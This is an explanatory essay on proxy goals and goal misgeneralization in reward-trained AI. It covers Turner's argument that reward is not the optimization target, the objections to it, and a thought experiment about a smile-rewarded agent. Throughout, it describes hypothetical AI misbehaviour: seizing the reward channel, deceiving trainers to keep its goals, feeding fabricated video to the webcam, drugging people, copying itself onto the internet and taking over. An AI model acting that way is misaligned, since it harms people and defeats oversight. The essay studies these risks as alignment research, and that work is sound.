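# Proxy goals in AI systems that do not seek reward

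## Why a system trained by reward may want something other than reward

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers have used it to train game-playing agents, robots, chatbots and coding agents. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about what a system trained this way ends up pursuing. It might pursue what its trainers intended, the reward itself, or a proxy goal, which is something that coincided with the trainers' aim during training but diverges from it in new conditions.

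Smiles are an old example. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, looked for an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that rules are ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine could search them for loopholes as a lawyer does, so he preferred to shape what the machine values. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more complex machines as their basic emotions, so that people's happiness would reinforce the machines' behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, and warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, since that might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths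 of unhappy people. He also suggested that machines learn to predict future happiness, along with measures of quality of life such as health and wealth.

Thirteen years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal "make us smile". Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes the AI's method: "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles." Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the goal as stated but not as people meant it. Patching the goal does not obviously help. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher describes Bostrom's next step, in which the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles and the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. In the talk *What happens when our computers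 get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) described a weak AI and a superintelligent one with the same goal. The weak one does useful or amusing things that make its user smile, and the strong one takes over the world and puts electrodes in people's faces. He called these "cartoon examples" and did not expect things to go wrong in exactly these ways.

Agar objects that such thought experiments support only the conditional claim that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed the goal of wiping out humanity. Agar thinks progress in AI is not likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Bostrom's smile example is similarly conditional, since it starts from an AI that already has the goal of making people smile. Hibbard's machine has a history of reinforcement but no stated goal, so saying what it would want requires an account of what reinforcement does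 to a machine.

### What reward does to a policy

Suppose a person wants a robot to put litter in a bin. The robot's policy is its mapping from what it observes to what it does. This robot observes only whether there is a wrapper on the floor and whether the wall in front of it is blue, and it can either sweep the patch of floor ahead into the bin or roll on. Its policy has two adjustable numbers, or weights, one for each observation. The robot adds up the weights of whatever it observes to get a sum *z*, then sweeps with probability 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Both weights start at zero, so at first it sweeps half the time.

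All the training happens in one blue room with a wrapper on the floor. When litter lands in the bin the trainer gives a reward of 1, and otherwise the reward is 0. A policy-gradient method, the kind of algorithm at issue in most of what follows, then changes each weight by this amount:

change in weight = step size × reward × (how fast the log-probability of the action just taken rises with that weight)

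With a step size of 1, a rewarded sweep raises each active weight by 1 minus the current probability of sweeping. The first success adds 0.5 to each weight, which raises the probability of sweeping from 50% to 73%. A second success brings both weights to about 0.77 and the probability to 82%. When the robot rolls on, the reward is zero and the weights don't change.

Training uses reward to change the robot's weights, but the robot does not use reward to choose its actions. Its policy does not take reward as input, predict it, or represent it in any other way. If the trainer left for good, the robot would keep sweeping.

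The example also shows that credit assignment, the step in training that determines which computations or actions to strengthen after a reward, can be imprecise. It strengthened the robot's response to the blue wall exactly as much as its response to the wrapper, since both were present at every success. The robot now sweeps 68% of the time in a white room with a wrapper on the floor, and just as often in a blue room with a clean floor, although nobody meant to reward it for responding to blue walls. A modern network has vastly more weights and takes long sequences of actions, so credit assignment has to distinguish among far more possible causes of a reward, but the training episodes are still its only source of information.

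### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, built a general argument on this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He first defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent could meet it without having an explicit idea of reward.

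Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there: that it will be fun to see friends, that the shop is nearby, that a slice close to the mouth should be bitten. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if they were already present and helped lead the person to eat. Someone who went in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would leave slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner grants that this is a path to becoming a reward optimizer, but he sees no reason why it should be the usual one.

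Turner then considers an AI whose trainer presses a button each time the AI puts trash in a can. Suppose the AI becomes clever enough to work out that the button drives its training. It could then press the button itself. Its past training strengthened its decisions about trash, so it would judge that plan by its effect on trash. Pressing the button would, over time, train the AI to press buttons instead of putting trash away, so its current goal gives it a reason not to press it. Turner thinks most learned goals would give the same reason, and that this is why people seldom "wirehead", or take direct control of their own reward signal.

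Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds in a footnote that the AI might well want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's goals. An agent with no interest in reward could therefore still seize the reward channel, and its different motive may not reassure its trainers much.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that seek it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things, so selecting for a result does not always produce agents that seek that result. His more direct argument is a toy case in which an agent receives reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world. Every agent that earns reward has reached the goal, and so has reached a red object. Selecting for reward therefore selects equally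 for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants red things, because both earn the same reward in every training episode.

Turner concludes that textbook convergence theorems do not apply "even in spirit" to agents that cannot explore every state. These theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward possible. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each estimate using the values of the states that can follow it. If a hugely rewarding drug exists on the far side of the world, these updates eventually raise the estimated value of every state on the way to it, and the optimal policy is to go and get it. The guarantee holds only because the procedure covers every state. A real agent cannot explore like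 that, because trying every action would soon destroy it, and an agent that has never taken the drug, or never pressed its own reward button, has never had an update from doing so.

He expects that an agent will first come to optimise "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward", meaning something that regularly accompanied reward in training. The reasoning about the button explains why the agent would then keep that goal. He thinks it may also have weaker, secondary values around reward itself, and he says he holds this model weakly. He considers people the best evidence against it, since some of them care strongly about reward for its own sake. He guesses that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

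### Where the argument is open to dispute

A note that Turner added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy directly from the results of its actions, as with the litter robot. Other agents choose actions by planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one called PlaNet, which generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores them with a learned estimate of reward. An estimate of reward therefore affects every choice PlaNet makes. Turner thought his main lessons would carry over to agents that plan, though different set-ups would be likely to produce different values. He had not analysed language models that are trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning, as chatbots are. He has since revised part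 of his position, as the section on coding agents explains.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to this argument in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first policy over time. The red-object case avoids this only by stipulating that pursuing the goal always earns as much reward as pursuing reward directly, a condition Christiano considered extremely strong. Human raters make mistakes, and whenever they do, an agent that aims for a high rating earns more reward than one that aims to do the work well.

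Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, replied that the order of events matters. If reward tracks the task closely in the first episodes, the agent may come to want the task, the reward or some mixture. An agent that wants the task and understands its situation may then avoid experiences that would change that goal. He would have softened Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Lukas Finnveden found Byrnes's story plausible where reward and task agree almost perfectly except in a few extreme cases, such as the AI taking over the reward channel. He found it less plausible where small discrepancies occur constantly, as when an AI that learns from human ratings can nearly always gain a little by working out what the rater wants to see. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often training separates the task from the reward, which will differ between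 systems.

If Turner is right about the agents he has in mind, they will not seize their reward signal merely because reward shaped them, which makes one route to a bad goal much less likely. But they may still not have the goal their trainers wanted. In the toy case, an agent that learned "reach red objects" does exactly as well in training as one that learned "reach the goal". Hibbard's machine could learn to value many things, including people's happiness, their smiles, the bare shape of a smile, the firing of the component that recognises smiles, and telling jokes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, thought it would end up making tiny molecular smiley faces. But the machine could also come to value people's happiness, and Turner drew a fairly hopeful conclusion. He advised designers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and to ask instead which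 patterns of reinforcement produce good motives in the agent.

### Proxy goals and goal misgeneralization

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations, but radically different behaviour in some new ones. The paper separates situations that distinguish the two goals from those that don't. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training there can never favour the intended goal over the proxy. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin *C*. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations met in training and those met later, becomes a worry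 when distinguishing situations are rare in training (a share α) and common afterwards (a share β).

They then prove that ordinary training can leave the proxy in place. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at that policy. After the shift, the same policy can lose more than β × *C*. For example, if 1% of training situations are distinguishing (α), the tolerance is 2% (ε), 90% of later situations are distinguishing (β) and the margin is 0.5 (*C*), an agent that looked almost perfect in training can fall more than 0.45 short of the best possible score in use. The theorem shows that training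 can produce such an agent, but not how likely this is.

The same arithmetic applies to the disagreement between Turner and Christiano, if we treat reward as the goal under training and honest completion of the task as the "proxy". When raters rarely make mistakes, an agent that does the task honestly loses very little reward, and imperfect training can leave it unchanged. The pressure towards seeking reward is harder to dismiss when raters often make mistakes, or when training is thorough enough to make ε very small.

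In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or be achieved more often on the way to it. Their analogy is again evolution. People care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, and food and love are much easier to recognise and come by from day to day. They also name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that survive in new conditions, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but much less so later. Realistic tasks can easily meet both.

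When an agent does carry a proxy into new conditions, the result is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term when a system's behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and not the intended one, but the system still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal. A system counts as having those capabilities if a little further tuning would bring them out. It need not represent the other goal internally or have a "desire" for it. "Goal" here describes what the behaviour accomplishes, so the litter robot can have a goal that involves blue walls without having anything like a wish.

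Pursuing the wrong goal is different from incompetence. If somebody mounts the litter robot's camera upside down and it bumps into the furniture, its skills have failed to carry over, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization. A robot that rolls smoothly from one clean blue room to the next, sweeping bare floors, still has its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues think this second kind of failure might be more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only has accidents. Ngo and colleagues add that a better model of the world, the usual remedy for a planning agent's blunders, makes the agent more effective at getting the wrong thing if the part that scores its plans is biased.

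In specification gaming, the system satisfies the literal test or instruction in a way its author did not intend, so the reward itself reinforces the wrong behaviour. Ngo and colleagues recount a case in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the raters rewarded it. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent can learn the wrong goal even when the feedback is correct in every training episode. Bostrom's story of paralysed faces is an example of specification gaming, because the AI achieves its goal exactly as stated. Hibbard's machine could fail either way. It might earn reward in training for grins unrelated to happiness, or it might see only genuine smiles and come to value the smiles themselves.

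### How bad a proxy can be

Reward-seeking is often seen as the extreme case. Besides the smiling faces example, Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to maximise its own future reward signal. In the IEET commentary's account, the AI takes control of the signal, fixes it at its maximum and uses every resource it can get to keep it there. None of the things that reward was supposed to encourage need happen.

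A proxy goal is as perverse as reward-seeking, in this sense, when an agent can satisfy it completely without achieving any of what the trainers wanted. The goal of making people smile meets that test, since everyone could smile while nobody is happy. So does "sweep wherever the wall is blue", which a robot can do perfectly without touching any litter. The robot does no significant harm, however, and neither does Bostrom's weak AI, which pursues the same goal as the strong one by telling jokes. How much damage a perverse proxy does depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone can still correct it. Other proxies fail the test because they preserve part of what the trainers wanted. A machine that came to value people's sincere laughter might neglect their health, but paralysing their faces would not achieve its goal.

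## A thought experiment: pressing the reward button whenever the AI makes you smile

In August 2022, as a follow-up to his essay on reward, Alex Turner asked other alignment researchers to imagine someone training a very large neural network with a future reinforcement learning algorithm. The network has a memory, has already learned a good deal about the world from training on other data, and controls an agent that acts both in reality and in simulations. The trainer watches remotely through a webcam, which the agent does not know about at first, and presses a button that delivers reward whenever the agent's activities make the trainer smile. The tasks get harder as the agent improves, until it is generally intelligent. Turner asked the researchers what would happen next.

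Turner described two standard answers and doubted both. In one, the agent makes a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it is strong enough to kill the trainer and press the button forever. Given his view of reward, Turner thought this possible but improbable. In the other, from Bostrom, the AI paralyses the trainer's face into a smile. Turner objected that this assumes training has given the agent one goal that outweighs everything else it has learned to care about, and that this goal matches the words people use to describe the set-up, "making someone smile".

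Turner tentatively expected the agent to have a range of habits, each triggered by particular situations and steering it towards things that had accompanied reward. Near a person, for instance, it might tell a joke. He thought something would probably go wrong, though he did not know what, and he could imagine outcomes that were "bad but not horrible". He was also 80% confident that it would be very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its values until they were consistent, cared only about the quantities researchers usually discuss, such as diamonds, happy people or reward. He thought it would also care about odd things, such as how often it had to look at a cube in a blue room. He wanted to know why researchers were designing complicated feedback schemes when they could not predict the result of such a simple one.

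### From a joke to a reward

Several things happen between the agent's joke and its reward. The webcam sends the trainer a picture of what the agent is doing. The trainer finds it funny, smiles and presses the button, and a computer registers the reward:

action → camera image → amusement → smile → button press → reward

These events nearly always occur together in training, so an agent could form a goal at any link and earn almost the same reward. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table below pairs one possible goal at each link with what an agent with that goal would have reason to do if it could drug people, fabricate images and build lifelike replicas.

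| Link | A goal the agent could form there | What the goal recommends to a very capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tell a joke when someone is near | Go on telling jokes, perhaps to replicas if they pass for people |
| Camera image | Have the webcam show funny scenes | Feed the webcam fabricated video, whether or not anyone is watching |
| Amusement | Have people feel amused | Drug people into constant hilarity, or build artificial people who find everything funny |
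| Smile | Have faces smile | Paralyse people's faces, or fill the room with smiling replicas |
| Button press | Have the button pressed | Drug or force the trainer to press it, or build a machine that does |
| Reward | Have a high reward recorded | Write the number into the computer directly and stop anyone from changing it |

Goals about the camera image, the smile, the press and the reward are all perverse in the sense defined earlier, since the agent could fully satisfy any of them without amusing anyone. The amusement goal keeps part of what the trainer wanted, although the agent might pursue it by drugging the trainer. This goal is in the middle of the chain, with worse goals on both sides, so goals do not get steadily safer the further they are from reward and the closer they are to the agent's own behaviour.

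The joke-telling goal looks mild mainly because of its wording in the table, which describes a habit of telling one joke at a time, triggered by a person's presence. An agent that instead wanted there to be as many jokes as possible would have a use for every computer and every source of power on Earth. The expected harm therefore depends on the form of the goal as well as its place in the chain, and much of the argument over Turner's question is about that form.

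Byrnes examined the button-press goal more closely in *Reward button alignment* (2025). An AI that wanted the button pressed might force people to press it repeatedly, or drug them so that they wanted to. It might accept a robot pressing the button, or build more buttons wired back to itself. Byrnes expects that it would probably try to wipe out most or all of humanity if it could, because people might interfere. He does not claim to know which of these it would choose, because the AI would be extending what it had learned to situations unlike any it had met, and he thinks that is always hard to predict.

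### Where in the chain the goal would settle

One commenter on Turner's question argued that the agent would fix on something early in the chain and keep aiming at it. Rewards start changing the agent's behaviour while its picture of the world is still too crude to include the trainer or the button, so its first useful habits must aim at things closer to its own actions. Some of these proxies could capture more than 90% of the available reward. Later the agent learns about the button and could aim at it directly, but the commenter supposed that its habits would by then have "friction", meaning that it is reluctant to replace a habit that has a good record with one it has barely tried, unless the new one is much better. A new habit that did ten times as well would replace the old one, but one that did only 1.1 times as well would not.

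A small calculation, again only an illustration, shows how much the size of the gain matters. Suppose an agent has an old habit with a strength of 90 and a new one with a strength of 10. It chooses between them in proportion to their strengths, and training adds whatever reward a habit earns to that habit's strength. Let *r* be the new habit's reward per try divided by the old one's. Leaving luck aside, by the time the old habit has grown by a factor *g*, the new one has grown by *g* to the power *r*. They draw level when

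*g*^(*r* − 1) = 9

If the old habit brings a reward of 1 per try and the new one brings 10, this takes about 35 tries, but if the new one brings 1.1, it takes about 600 billion.

Under this rule the better habit eventually wins, whereas the commenter thought the old one could push it out for good. In practice the difference may not matter, because training would stop long before the 600-billionth try. The larger weakness is that the model agent learns only from its own record. An agent that can work out in advance that pressing the button earns more reward does not need billions of tries. The commenter accepted that friction mainly describes less advanced systems, and that an agent already devoted to reward could easily test and adopt a better method. But strategic thinking of that kind would probably develop after the agent's values had formed. The agent would then use it to protect those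 values, deceiving its trainers if necessary.

Byrnes describes the opposing pressure in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He has in mind "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody has built yet and which would plan using a learned estimate of how good each outcome is. Every reward corrects that estimate, so the AI's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If signs of human happiness earn reward, training steadily pushes the AI towards forcing people to produce them. But as Byrnes said in his reply to Christiano, an agent may avoid experiences that would change its goals, much as he refuses to try cigarettes in case he comes to crave them. An AI could keep an early proxy this way, which would help if the proxy is a good one but would be a problem if the trainers wanted to correct it.

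The commenter also applied the friction argument to smiles. Because the trainer's smile is only one step from the button press, the commenter thought the agent was about as likely to end up valuing one as the other, and very unlikely to value either. It would more probably value something upstream of whatever makes the trainer smile, possibly something very strange. Turner's set-up supports this, at least early in training. The webcam films the agent, not the trainer, so the agent sees neither the smile nor the button.

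What the agent can see also matters a great deal in Byrnes's account of the reward button. He thinks a brain-like AI would come to want the press if it could watch it happen, for example on a video feed. The press would then be a conspicuous event just before every reward, so credit assignment would easily attach value to it. The AI would also need a good understanding of the world beforehand and no competing source of reward strong enough to outweigh the button. It would not need millions of presses. Byrnes points out that he can taste a restaurant's food once and then skillfully find his way back, even working out the bus route during roadworks.

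Byrnes expects a different result if the developers hide the button. In his example, an AI sends an email, and the developers pause it, read the email, choose a score and restart the AI with the reward arriving at once. The AI never sees anyone judging it, so sending a good email feels satisfying, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. Turner's setup, in which the trainer is out of sight, is much closer to this arrangement. Byrnes's example and the friction argument therefore both point to a goal near the agent's own actions, but Byrnes still expects an AI trained with a hidden button to try to copy itself onto the internet and gather power.

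Another commenter thought the agent might reach the button more directly. Turner's network has learned from other data before the first press, and if that data includes text, some of it may describe reward buttons and even AIs that people reward for making them smile. The agent could recognise its situation, predict that an AI in such a story would go for the button, and do the same. If this worked, training would reinforce it, producing an agent that presses reward buttons. One reply was that knowing about reward is different from wanting it, and that people know about their brains' reward systems without caring mainly about them. That seems right, but the commenter's scenario needs only one successful attempt, even by an agent that doesn't already want reward. Turner's essay relied on the agent never having pressed its button, and an agent trained on such text is more likely to press it.

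### A few goals or many habits

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed a different part of Turner's answer, saying one could "probably rule out" the spread of habits because training favours compact policies. For example, a tiny network with ten weights, each either 0 or 1, has 1,024 possible settings. A policy that depends on only three of the weights leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it, while a policy that depends on six leaves four free, so only 16 settings produce it. If training picked at random among settings that earn the reward, it would find the three-weight policy eight times as often.

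Wentworth combined this with an idea from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A general method for solving problems, together with a few simple goals, takes up less room than a long list of responses to particular situations, because the agent can work out its responses as it needs them. He therefore expected a small set of simple values. He roughly guessed that human values come from some tens of simple proxies, and he thought modern machine learning would probably produce fewer. These proxies would have to track reward almost perfectly in training, or training would have selected something else. He did not say which proxies they would be, but the candidates included button presses, smiles and anything equally compact.

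Wentworth argues that a proxy must fit the reward almost perfectly to survive training, so one that captures only 90% of the reward would be trained away. He therefore disagrees with the friction argument as well as with Turner. Much of his case depends on how strongly real training favours compactness, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does so in the way he needs.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from the same month, criticizes both *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Wentworth. It starts from the usual measure of a program's complexity, the length of the shortest code that would produce it, which ignores running time. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order can be very short, but it is too slow to be useful. When a neural network is trained, by contrast, the amount of computation it can use is fixed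 in advance. The essay imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training has to find the weights that do best within those limits. A network that uses some of its computation to compare possible plans has less left for running a good policy, so the essay concludes that training may well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

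The essay makes some exceptions. Search could still help in a randomly generated maze, which has no regularities to exploit. And a system can have a goal without searching, as a thermostat does when it compares the temperature of the room with the temperature set on its dial. So even if the essay is right, the smile-trained agent could have a single goal.

A comment under the essay raises a difficulty with the idea that compact policies fill more of the space of possible weights. Suppose a model is just a square matrix of numbers. Matrices without an inverse produce simpler behaviour, and each simple behaviour takes up more of the space than any single complicated one. But a matrix chosen at random will almost certainly have an inverse, because there are so many more complicated behaviours. The same thing can happen in the ten-weight network. If twenty different bundles of habits earn the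 reward, each with 16 settings of its own, together they have 320 settings, compared with 128 for the compact policy. It is also unclear how far volume explains what networks learn. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, note that the conventional explanation for networks' success on new data is gradient descent, and they treat the volume account as a hypothesis for theoretical study.

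Some of the disagreement came from the word "search". Wentworth used it to mean any general routine that takes in a problem and returns a plan, not specifically listing options and scoring each one. He expected such a routine to use stored solutions and rules of thumb. Turner had objected that constant searching would waste computation and that people, the one known example of general intelligence, do not search in every situation to optimise a simple objective. After Wentworth explained what he meant, Turner replied that he had been imagining roughly the same thing. They could agree that the smile-trained agent would have a capable planner and still disagree about what goals the agent would use it to pursue.

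One commenter accepted Wentworth's conclusion only for systems trained on a huge variety of tasks, because an agent that learns only to make someone smile gains little from general planning. Turner's agent trains until it is generally intelligent, so it probably does need a planner, but that doesn't mean it needs only a few fixed goals. Another participant pointed out that a network can compress its goals just as it compresses its plans. It could store a compact process that produces a goal to suit each situation, rather than memorising a goal for every situation or having one goal for all of them.

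This led to a long exchange about whether the difference was only a matter of wording. A person who plays chess and football tries to checkmate in one and score in the other, and an observer might say that the person's real goal is winning. The defender of per-situation goals replied that a process for producing goals is not itself a goal, just as a language model is not a collection of sentences.

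If the agent in the thought experiment has the fixed goal of amusing people, it will compare jokes with drugs as ways to do that, and may find drugs more effective. If it instead forms its goals on the spot, meeting a bored person may give it the goal of telling a joke, and it will then look for the best joke without considering drugs. The second kind of agent is safer in familiar situations, but nobody knows what goal it would form in a situation unlike any in its training.

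### If the habits merge

Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, asked whether superhuman AI would be a ruthlessly coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A commenter on Turner's question suggested that AI might be both at different times. On this view, less intelligent systems have the spread of habits that Turner describes. As systems become more intelligent, they unify those habits under more abstract concepts, and the unified habits amount to large-scale goals.

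This might happen to the smile-trained agent. It has learned to tell jokes to adults, pull faces at children and fall over theatrically when a room goes quiet. Once it has the concept of amusement, it can see what these habits have in common, and the goal "amuse people" may replace them in its planning. It can then consider methods outside those habits, including drugs.

Another commenter thought that most of the things this training could reinforce would lead to disaster if the agent extended them into a coherent plan. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without opposition, so the agent would gather power and override people's wishes. So8res, criticising Turner's proposal to train an AI around diamonds, similarly expects that a powerful agent would fill the universe with something other than diamond, because it would be optimising "shattered correlates" of the training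 objective.

Both predictions hold only if the agent ends up trying to maximise something open-ended, and noticing what several habits have in common does not make an agent do that. A person who realises that all their hobbies involve being outdoors need not try to maximise time outdoors. The smile-trained agent might also have learned to stop joking when someone looks upset, and that habit could still limit its plans. Turner expects reflection to produce a mixture of values, including odd ones nobody thought of. This makes a pure smile-maximiser less likely but does not make the mixture safe.

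Some participants in the discussion did not think anyone was defending the paralysed face as a prediction. One asked who believed that the AI would care about literally making someone smile, and noted that Yudkowsky's version ended in tiny molecular smiley faces, which were themselves supposed to be less strange than the real result. Another, who had often repeated such stories, said their point was that nobody knew how to rule them out, not that they were plausible or likely, so something equally bad and harder to foresee might happen. This participant said the field needed an argument that could rule out such outcomes, at least with some probability and under stated assumptions.

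On this reading, Turner's objection that a paralysed face is an unlikely result does not refute the story, because the story only has to describe one of many bad results that remain possible. But it is then no evidence of how likely a bad result is. The same is true of Turner's milder outcomes, which he too offered as plausible stories.

### People, friends and reward

Turner and Pope think researchers have neglected the best evidence available, which comes from people. People are generally intelligent, and reward in the brain shapes what they learn, yet most of them care about friends, families and many other things more than about reward. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, develops this observation into an account of human values called shard theory. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have shaped and that certain situations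 activate. For example, a baby who enjoys juice first learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move towards one across the room, and later to work out where one might be. Seeing a juice pouch then pushes the baby's decisions towards drinking juice. Other shards push towards other things, and what the person does depends on how strongly each shard is active.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, describes a person whose brain produces reward when a friend smiles. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to seek the friend's company again. The person comes to value time with the friend rather than the smile that triggered the reward, and few people would want a friend's face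 frozen in a grin. If AI training worked in a similar way, a trainer who rewarded an agent for smiles might produce an agent that wants something better than smiles.

However, people do sometimes come to want the reward itself. Byrnes compares the reward button to an addictive drug, which a person or animal will want again after a few doses. Rats that can press a lever to stimulate their brain's reward system will do so until they are exhausted, ignoring food and water even when they are starving. In Byrnes's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist imagines a machine that hands out a delicious cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. People who used it would come to want the cookies rather than the clouds, and would forget about the clouds if they could safely break into the machine. On this view, the agent would likewise want the reward, and the trainer's smile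 would matter to it only as a way to get that reward.

A commenter on Byrnes's proposal objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one. An AI might also treat its desire for the button as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it. Byrnes answered that addicts resist because they have many other innate drives, whereas in his proposal the developers first switch off the competing drives. He compared the result to depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal. Turner's trainer doesn't switch off competing drives, so the smile-trained agent might have other desires that lead it to resist.

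Researchers also disagree about how much reward shapes human values. People imitate others from infancy, and most of the ideas that guide their long-term plans probably come from what they have heard and seen. A person on a diet can resist a carton of juice by thinking about whether to drink it. A dog that had the same experiences as a child would still grow up with different values. Some critics add that people learn to get along with others who are about as powerful as themselves, and that this might not carry over to a much more powerful AI. Shard theory's defenders point to loving parents and to people who care about animals, and argue that researchers should learn how such values form before deciding that the process can't work in a machine.

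Byrnes gives a more specific reason for doubt in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He thinks the human brain has an unusual kind of reward, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes a person feel good when someone else seems pleased with them. It is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other, but it also works when a person imagines what someone absent would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day for most people, and that it explains why they take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. An AI trained by reinforcement learning would have nothing like it unless programmers put it in, and he says they do not yet know how. He makes a partial exception for language models, which learn from human writing and so pick up some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in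 people.

Turner's trainer, who sits at a distance and presses a button, supplies a much simpler reward than this. Byrnes considers a similar case, in which someone secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would develop something like a desire to be noticed following the rules, rather than pride in following them, and that it would be ruthless and deceptive about getting noticed. The equivalent for the smile-trained agent would be a desire to be seen being funny, which it could satisfy with fabricated video once it found out about the webcam.

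## Smile detectors and the most smile-like object

Hibbard's 2001 plan needed a detector, a learned component that signals when a happy person is present. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it would, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected, and they argued by email that June. Yudkowsky explained his position more fully two years later in *Magical Categories*.

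### Two ways to sort the same pictures

The essay retells an old story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about a neural network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of the photographs, and it sorted the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

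Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that learns from eleven labelled pictures: three smiles as positive examples, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative examples. The AI becomes a superintelligence and encounters eleven new things: one smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the training labels includes only the new smile, while another also includes both molecular smiley faces. The AI can't use the labels to choose between these concepts, because it saw no molecular smiley faces in training.

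A great many other concepts also fit the labels. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept classifies every possible image as "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

A strip of three black-or-white pixels has 8 possible images. Each way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a concept, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible concepts. Labels for five of the images leave 8 concepts that fit. Any unlabeled image is a smile under four of those concepts and not under the other four. For images of any size, a learner that treated all concepts as equally likely could not use labels on some images to predict the rest. To learn from labels, it needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to favor some concepts over others.

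The count applies to every learned category, including cats and handwritten digits, which networks learn well. It shows that the labels alone cannot exclude molecular smiley faces, but not that a real network would include them. To show that it would, Yudkowsky needs a reason to think the network's bias will differ from what people want.

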